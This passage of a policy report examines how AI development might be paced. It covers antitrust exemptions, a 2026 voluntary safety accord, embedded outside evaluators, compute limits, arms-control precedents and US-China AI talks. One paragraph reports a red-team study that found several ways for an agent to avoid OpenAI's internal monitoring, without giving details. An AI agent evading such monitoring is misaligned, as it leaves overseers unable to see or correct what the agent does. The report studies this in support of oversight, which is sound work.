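| An amendment to the joint research law (Felstead) | Temporary pauses linked to a specific danger | Congress would have to permit some limits on output |
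| New guidelines from the two agencies | Good-faith safety research | Private plaintiffs could still sue |
| A "business review", in which the Justice Department gives its view of a specific plan | The plan that the companies submit | Private plaintiffs could still sue |

*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes the Banks–Schiff bill as a narrow exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill.

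In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published anonymous answers from antitrust experts it had surveyed. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the 1978 engineers' case arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, and preferred guidance partly because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

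Some critics distrust the request itself. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that he proposed slowing the race when Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. A leading company does gain if everyone slows down and keeps their current positions. This is a good reason for the government to set or supervise any limit on pace, but a much weaker objection to letting companies warn one another about dangerous model behaviour.

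Even if the US exempted a joint slowdown from its antitrust law, the companies could still face a case in the EU. EU competition law covers agreements between foreign companies if they affect the European market, and the EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On social media, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". But on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, he signed a voluntary safety agreement with six companies. The agreement's name uses "super intelligence", which he ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

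The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
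2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later, but it has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. The meetings could raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm that Gan cites, and the accord did not come with an exemption.

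Trump defended the accord by arguing that companies can police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that he called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

Self-regulation has practical advantages. The companies could start without waiting for Congress. The accord also brought together companies that disagree about the danger, and it asks each to make particular people responsible for finding and fixing problems. The four layers directly address poor internal control, which the administration sees as the main problem, but they do much less if the main problem is that every company gains by moving faster.

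### Why Gan expects the race to continue

In Gan's model, the accord does not slow development because each company can still use as much computing power as it likes for capability research, and arriving early still improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would not change this incentive.

A voluntary promise about speed would also fail in the model. If all three companies adopted the slow pace that is best for them jointly, each could gain by speeding up to win the prize.

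Audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more safety work, although racing companies would cancel part of the gain by speeding up. If every company doubled the share of its computing power used for safety to 10%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 68%.

Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If each month of research produced twice as much knowledge, the probability would fall to 44% even after the companies sped up.

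Gan does not model how well the controls and audits work in practice, or the delay they could cause if a determined board committee held up training until staff had fixed a serious problem. The accord, as reported, does not require a company to pause training during the fix, so the committee would have to choose safety over speed while the company's rivals continued.

Audit results could also help companies trust one another. This matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model because pacing depends on seeing what a rival has built. However, the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

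### What happened to the promises of 2023

The Biden administration had already tried voluntary promises. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September. Apple joined in July 2024, but xAI never did.

The companies promised to test their models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and let outsiders report weaknesses. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publicly describe their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI to help with major social problems.

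| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Outside checks | Outside experts help test models | An independent auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Public reporting | Models' abilities, limits and suitable uses | Not required for audit results |
| Penalties | None | None |
| Limit on speed | None | None |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the 16 companies had kept their eight commitments. It scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed list of criteria drawn from those commitments.

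The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this, so the other five averaged a little over 50%.

A company that scored zero may still have had good security for its weights and kept the details private, which can be sensible when the aim is to stop thieves. The average also includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which do not compete to build the most capable general models, so it is a poor measure of frontier developers alone.

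The study cannot show how much the promises changed what companies did, because it doesn't compare the signatories with similar companies that promised nothing. Some signatories were already testing their models and publishing reports before July 2023. A high score may therefore reflect practices a company already had, and the same may be true of signing the EU's code of practice.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they keep each promise, in a form that others can check. The accord's outside auditors make verification stronger than it was in 2023, but the public may learn even less about the results. If companies keep their audits private, researchers will find it hard to score the accord in the same way.

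### Evaluators inside the companies

The most concrete change since September has been giving outside evaluators regular access to a company's internal work. Amodei promised this access at Anthropic without waiting for competitors, and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

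On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

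In an earlier test with such access, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) also reports that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every such training run for its most capable models.

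The accord deserves little credit for these examples. Anthropic made its promise before the accord existed, and METR tested OpenAI's system as it stood in July. The accord may matter more for signatories that would not otherwise have let auditors in.

Embedded evaluators could also ease the conflict between competition law and pacing. Companies need to know whether their rivals are secretly racing, but competition authorities are wary of rivals exchanging plans for future products. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping to a limit without revealing anything else. The companies would still need legal permission to agree on the limit, since using an intermediary does not make an illegal agreement lawful. They could also end the evaluators' access unless a law required them to maintain it.

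### Measuring the pace

Limiting the pace of AI development also requires a way to measure it. Laws such as California's SB 53 use the number of operations in a training run, but Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) casts doubt on that approach. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations.

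*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company limited to 10²⁶ operations per training run could, after one year, build a model that would have needed 6 × 10²⁶ operations at the start, and after two years, one that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁷. A fixed limit would therefore slow the company's progress but not stop it.

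Kaplan still describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to discover better algorithms as well as to train models, so limiting the total a company uses for research, as Gan's common rule does, might work better than limiting each training run. But inspectors can more easily estimate the size of one training run than decide which of a company's thousands of experiments count as capability research, especially when the same work can improve both capability and safety.

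## Arms control cases of one-sided restraint and withdrawal

Governments tried one-sided restraint with nuclear and biological weapons decades before anyone proposed it for AI. Unlike the models and short experiments, these cases involve governments with a great deal to lose, and enough time has passed to see which results lasted. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood turned the idea into a method called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT).

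### Osgood's method

Osgood thought the superpowers copied each other's hostile moves so reliably that they might copy peaceful ones too. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his description of GRIT as "an arms race in reverse". A government that follows the method:

- announces a policy of reducing tension and says what it will do first
- carries out that concession on time, even if the rival has promised nothing
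- invites the rival to make a concession of its own
- keeps the weapons it needs to defend itself and to retaliate
- makes larger concessions if the rival responds, and answers any hostile act in proportion

Bunn (2023) explains in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* that the first step should be large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger the country. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a student newspaper's report of a talk by Osgood, gives two examples: the United States could withdraw from some foreign bases, or it could make its early-warning system work in both directions to show that it did not intend to strike first.

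Supporters disagreed about how hard a government should press the other side to reciprocate. Osgood wanted an explicit invitation, but the 1965 essay *Unilateral Initiatives* considered a step genuine only if the government did not demand a matching one.

Osgood also wanted governments to continue their one-sided restraint for a long time even without a response, which gives a hostile rival time to take advantage. Bidgood notes that Osgood's 1980 version of the proposal put much more weight on protecting the country if the rival cheated. She also cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a rival may keep its word on small matters and break it when the stakes are higher.

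### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it was halting nuclear tests. It had just finished a series and the United States was about to start one, so Moscow gave up little by halting, and the move embarrassed Washington. In recollections published by ADST (2016), the American diplomat Alexander Akalovsky doubted that the Soviets had wanted the permanent ban they proposed in 1957, because "they knew we wouldn't buy it".

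But public fear of radioactive fallout was growing, and President Eisenhower was interested in halting tests. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year, starting when negotiations opened on 31 October, if the Soviet Union did the same.

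All three nuclear powers hurried to test before that date, and the Soviet Union continued for a few days after it. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said these late tests released the United States from its offer, but he kept the suspension "for the time being", showing the patience that Osgood would later recommend. The Soviet Union then stopped testing, and neither superpower tested again for almost three years.

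The moratorium on nuclear testing had no inspections, and soon it had no fixed end date. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to test unless the Western powers did (N.Z. Press Association, *Atom Tests*). That December, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing after giving notice, and said its laboratories would continue to develop weapons in the meantime (Eisenhower, *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). France, which had never joined, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

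On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. It exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, so it must have prepared for the tests during the halt. Moscow blamed the French tests and Western hostility. Burr and Montford also point to pressure on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, from his military.

A treaty might have held better, but the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States first wanted 20 a year, and President Kennedy was later willing to consider five, but the Soviets never offered more than three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

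In his *American University Commencement* speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy (1963) pledged not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The pledge left the United States free to test underground, although Bunn describes it as a halt to all testing. The Soviets stopped jamming American broadcasts so that their citizens could hear the speech, and held no atmospheric tests. On 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

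Historians disagree over whether Kennedy was using Osgood's method. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), also by Bunn, says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But according to *Clinton St. Quarterly*, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

The speech also came after much of the diplomacy. Kennedy announced talks that the three leaders had already agreed to hold, and mentioned a proposed hotline that people often count among the speech's results. The United States had offered the same limited test ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. By 1963 the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev wanted to isolate China and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Kennedy's pledge probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept a treaty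 he had come to want.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is still in force. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) shows that the US and Soviet governments avoided complaining publicly about possible breaches. But underground testing became routine, and the arms race continued.

As part of the broader thaw, the United States and the Soviet Union made matching cuts in military budgets and in the production of nuclear material. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought Washington ended the thaw in the autumn of 1963 partly because the Soviets had begun making their own offers and the administration feared losing control of the process. Bunn replies that Etzioni overlooked further initiatives under President Johnson.

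### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defence. He extended the ban to toxins three months later. His advisers had concluded that germs acted slowly and depended on the weather, and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would also help poorer countries more than the United States. Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), treats this low military value as a major reason for it.

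The United States destroyed its stocks and turned part of its main laboratory, Fort Detrick, over to cancer research. In 1975, however, a Senate inquiry learned that CIA officers had disobeyed Nixon's orders and kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin.

The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a separate treaty on biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 with no inspection system. Soviet leaders signed it and then greatly expanded their secret programme, using a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

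One explanation is that the Soviets did not believe Nixon. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had hidden their programme. US intelligence may have encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false information about American weapons research.

Another explanation is that Soviet leaders saw an opportunity. Genetic engineering was just beginning, leading biologists promised new weapons, and there would be no inspections. Soviet disbelief in American restraint may explain why the programme started, but it is a weaker explanation for why the programme lasted two decades. American restraint helped produce a treaty that now has more than 180 members, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union, the most important rival.

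### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. He extended the halt several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

The Reagan administration considered the offer propaganda, since the Soviets had recently completed a round of tests. It also wanted to keep testing, both to maintain its warheads and to develop new weapons, including a missile-defence laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Officials said they could not verify a ban. Gorbachev weakened that objection in 1986 by letting American seismologists from a private environmental group set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. The administration still did not change its policy, which suggests that it cared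 less about verification than about continuing to test.

The moratorium still had some effect. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to stop most American tests for a year, though it dropped the demand before Reagan met Gorbachev that October. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits scientists on both sides with making the Soviet government more open to inspection. In 1988 each superpower measured an explosion at the other's test site.

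Gorbachev announced another moratorium on nuclear testing in October 1991. This time Congress passed an American moratorium within a year, and the United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since September 1992. The offer had hardly changed, but the Cold War had ended and the United States had much less reason to develop new warheads.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms meant for use on or near a battlefield. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev made largely matching promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin renewed them for Russia in January 1992.

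These promises led to some of the deepest nuclear cuts ever made, but their exact size is unknown. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, put the reduction at 25,000 or more. The governments never agreed on a starting number or allowed inspections, so nobody can check Russia's claim to have cut 75% of its tactical weapons.

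The United States and Russia also understood the promises differently. Americans took "central storage" to mean somewhere far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the weapons. Russia meant any storage site run by a particular department of its defence ministry, including some at naval bases. In 2007 the general in charge of those sites said that Russia could put the weapons back on ships if necessary.

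In 2004 Russia said the promises no longer bound it but continued the reductions, and in 2018 it called them "fully relevant". Sokov and Potter describe a trade-off between speed and durability. Gorbachev had proposed a treaty with verification, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed.

Both governments already wanted the cuts, though the exchange resembled Osgood's method. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and armed members of an Azerbaijani nationalist movement had tried to seize nuclear weapons. The Soviet military was already removing tactical weapons from most of the outlying republics before Bush's announcement, which gave Gorbachev a quick way to remove more of them without appearing to give in.

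A similar approach failed in 2013, when Russia did not share the aim. President Obama proposed that both countries cut their treaty limit on long-range warheads by about a third through a joint declaration. Russia refused to discuss lower limits unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

### Leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each side feared that an effective shield would let the other attack without suffering retaliation, and would have built more missiles to overcome such a shield. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the treaty, because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran.

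President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads each. The two countries still agreed to cut deployed long-range warheads, in a treaty the presidents signed in May 2002. Bush had offered to make these cuts without a treaty, following the example of 1991, but Putin wanted a binding text. Sokov and Potter describe the treaty as extremely short and close to a joint statement.

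In March 2018, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a gliding warhead that can manoeuvre around defences, and said they were Russia's response to the American withdrawal. Until then, supporters of the withdrawal had been able to say for more than a decade that it had not started an arms race.

That is only partly convincing. Work on gliding warheads began in the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and Russia had to replace its ageing missiles anyway. But Russia was too poor in 2002 to respond on a large scale, so its early calm does not prove it was content. China, which was never party to the treaty, has since built hundreds of new missile silos, and American missile defence is one of several likely reasons.

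### When restraint brought a response

The table compares the four cases of restraint, with the two test-ban episodes on separate rows.

| Restraint | Military cost to the side that acted first | Could the other side see it? | Did the other side want the same? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Low, just after a test series | Yes, except for small underground tests | Eisenhower did, but the Pentagon did not | A shared halt of almost three years |
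| Kennedy's pledge, 1963 | Low, because underground tests continued | Yes | Yes | A treaty within two months |
| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Low, because nuclear weapons remained | Partly | No | A treaty, and secret cheating |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Moderate, because it covered all tests | Yes | No | None from the Reagan administration |
| Bush's initiative, 1991 | Low | Partly | Yes, urgently | Deep cuts within a few years |

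What the other side wanted seems to have mattered most in whether it responded to restraint. Kennedy and Gorbachev each got a response to an offer that the same rival had rejected a few years earlier. Being easy to observe was not enough to get restraint reciprocated in 1985, and the cuts of 1991 went ahead although they were hard to observe. But when the other side wanted the weapons, as in 1972, it could sign a treaty and break it because compliance was hard to observe.

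Because restraint required little military sacrifice, it was easier to offer but also less convincing. A rival learns little about a government's intentions when that government gives up something it no longer needs.

These are a few famous cases, and we can't observe what would have happened without the unilateral step. Its main effect may have been speed. Bush and Gorbachev exchanged promises in eight days, whereas the talks on a test ban had taken almost five years.

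### Where the comparison with AI holds

Fallout from nuclear tests crossed borders and also harmed people in the country that tested, as a catastrophe from a frontier model could. Governments therefore had a reason to stop testing even if they did not trust each other. If American and Chinese leaders both fear losing control of AI, a unilateral step could start a similar exchange of restraint. If one of them mainly wants to win, the closer precedent is the Soviet moratorium of 1985, which the United States did not join.

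Reputation would also slow any response, as it did when Soviet scientists dismissed Nixon's announcement. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that rivals judge a country more by its actions than its words and tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. He argues that racing hard makes it harder to reassure rivals, but that restraint may not improve a country's image much.

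### Where it fails

Eisenhower could stop American tests by giving an order, because the government owned the bombs. Companies build frontier AI, so a president who wanted them to pause would need a law or their agreement. A pause could also cost them billions of dollars in sales, even if it did not weaken the military. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think companies may influence how AI spreads as much as states do.

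Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground, but a training run produces no comparable signal. If the United States stopped its companies from training new models for two months, China might see nothing unusual unless inspectors could confirm the pause, because developers often go that long between major releases.

Inspection is also harder for countries to accept for AI than for nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe point out that inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's military forces, but military and civilian AI are so alike that inspecting them would expose secrets. AI is closer to biology, where a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can look alike. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control.

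That conclusion is strongest for limits on what models may do. Limits on computing power would be easier to check because large data centres are visible from space and use as much electricity as a city. Vaynman and Volpe also expect companies to keep announcing breakthroughs because publicity is profitable, although a government could hide military work behind this commercial activity.

Restraint in AI is also easy to undo. The United States would need years to rebuild the warheads it dismantled after 1991, but a developer can restart a paused training run from a saved copy almost at once. Reversibility helps make early concessions safe for the side making them, as Osgood wanted, but it gives the rival less reason to believe the restraint will last. The test moratorium had the same weakness, because weapons research continued throughout and the Soviet Union was ready to test whenever it chose.

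A government could instead make a change that is slower to reverse. Vaynman and Volpe note that military missiles and space rockets looked alike in the 1960s. The superpowers then put missiles in hardened underground silos and kept launching space rockets from open pads, which made them easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe want distinct hardware for military AI for the same reason. Distinct hardware would give inspectors something to check without opening every commercial model, though it would not slow anyone down.

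## Talks between the United States and China, and between national safety institutes

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in May 2024, then none for more than two years. Contact resumed in 2026, and that September the two presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither agreement limits what either country may build. Both governments kept acting alone during this period, so its history gives some idea of how much contact can continue despite new restrictions.

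### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold the first US-China talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists delegates from three parts of the US government and six Chinese bodies. US officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, interpreted this as an objection to chip export controls.

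The meeting produced no joint statement or project. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes this to a mismatch between the technical experts sent by the Americans and the political officials sent by the Chinese, which caused the discussion to drift into trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* faults both sides for sending generalists with no authority over frontier models. In August 2024 the two governments agreed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but it never took place under Biden.

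Biden and Xi made one joint statement, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account includes the same commitment. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before.

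Neither government gave up much by making the statement. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each already favoured the policy for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only when and where to announce it. Sullivan later admitted, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), that the statement may sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit". It also doesn't provide for inspections, so neither country can check that the other complies.

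### Why contact stopped and restarted

No single American or Chinese measure ended the talks. An official from the outgoing administration told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's team to continue them, but that it was "far more laissez-faire" and showed little interest. The newspaper's report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), says the two governments changed course because both were alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company announced in April 2026.

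Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing that May. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that they had agreed to start a government dialogue, but the White House made no matching announcement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* collects American officials' comments from interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Trump said he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other".

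### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

Before the first round, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the Americans hoped to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks by AI and planned to complain about distillation. They also suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information. The article also reported that Chinese officials doubted that the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, and that a blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that any limits apply equally to both countries.

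The two sides held the dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue therefore had senior negotiators who already met regularly, but a trade dispute could interrupt it. Roytburg noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments published almost identical texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said the two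 countries would speed up work on military crisis communications.

The Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan attributes the channel to a near miss at sea. On 18 September, CNN reported that an AI chatbot had led US special forces to believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. They were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the chatbot's claim. Neither government has linked this event to the channel, and American officials were already discussing an emergency one in May. But such a channel is meant for incidents like this, because a boarding based on an AI error could look like a deliberate attack.

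According to Wang, the governments had also not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, and Beijing did not want Washington to set that threshold alone.

### What is in writing

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the nuclear statement, but Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the meeting. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

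| Date | Step | Reason the United States gave | Reason China gave | What is in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks | Open communication helps manage competition responsibly | To carry out what the presidents had agreed in California | Separate summaries |
| 16 November 2024 | Nuclear statement | To address AI risks and improve safety | The same | The same commitment in both accounts |
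| 19 May 2026 | Agreement to start a dialogue | To keep powerful models from non-state actors | Two major AI powers should promote development and governance together | A Chinese announcement, with only interviews on the American side |
| 26 September 2026 | Regular dialogue and incident channel | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same, and to prevent misuse | Almost identical texts |
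| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed | To keep AI "always under human control" | China's general statement, but not the military agreement |

### Did chip controls make the talks harder?

Several meetings between the two countries took place within days or weeks of a new American restriction, which suggests that the restrictions did not stop China from talking.

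| American measure | Contact that followed | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023: wider chip controls | 15 November 2023: agreement to hold AI talks | 29 |
| 7 May 2024: Washington revokes some licences to supply Huawei | 14 May 2024: Geneva talks | 7 |
| 11 November 2024: Washington stops the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers | 16 November 2024: nuclear statement | 5 |
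| 8 September 2026: US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | 20 September 2026: first round of the new dialogue | 12 |
| November 2026: tighter chip restrictions | 19 November 2026: Shenzhen meeting | Shortly before |

The distillation charge was an accusation rather than a control. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, is the source for the details of the November restrictions. Washington also tightened its rules so often that almost any meeting would have followed a recent restriction. The dates therefore show that talks can continue after new controls, but not how much more the two sides would have achieved without those controls.

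Relaxing the controls did not restart the talks either. Washington allowed sales of H20 and H200 chips months before the governments agreed to a new dialogue, which they did only after Mythos appeared. Disputes over Taiwan have been a more reliable cause of breakdowns. In July 2024, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, but the next month it agreed to a second round of talks on AI.

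The controls probably affected what the talks covered. China spent part of the Geneva meeting protesting against them, and Xi criticised American "small yard, high fences" policies in Lima, as WBHM's *Biden and Xi take a first step* reported. In 2026 the governments kept chip controls largely out of their talks. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the controls were "not a major topic" in Beijing in May, according to Fudan University, and that they were not on the agenda in September.

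Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes three positions on what Washington should do:

- Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, wants tighter ones alongside the talks, so that the United States can write its own safety rules and then press China to adopt them.
- Paul Triolo, a consultant, thinks that publicly describing Chinese progress as theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder.
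- Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would offer looser controls in return for a safety pact.

Bessent, like McGuire, credits the American lead for China's willingness to talk. But China also agreed to talks in 2023, before that lead had caused the kind of alarm that Mythos did. Mallaby's proposed trade is untested because Washington has never offered to relax a chip control in return for a limit on AI.

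Beijing's response to Amodei's September essay offers some support for Triolo. Amodei called for both cooperation with China and continued chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry responded by warning of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Whether the offence was real or for show, Chinese officials still attended the dialogue six days later.

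### What the national institutes do together

Most joint technical work on AI safety takes place between governments that already trust each other. Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute in 2023, and in November 2024 they joined eight other members, including Japan, Singapore and the European Commission, in an international network that did not include China. The institutes share research and run joint exercises in which several test the same model and compare results. If the results differ, they can find out whether the cause is the model, the language of the questions or the way each institute ran the test.

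Common measurement methods could make a later agreement on limits possible, since two governments cannot enforce the same danger threshold if they measure danger differently. But the network has no power to approve or block a model.

In February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 others, including China, supported. All three countries had signed the declaration at Britain's 2023 summit. The Paris declaration called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI and was not binding. The British government said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The United States gave no detailed reason, though Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

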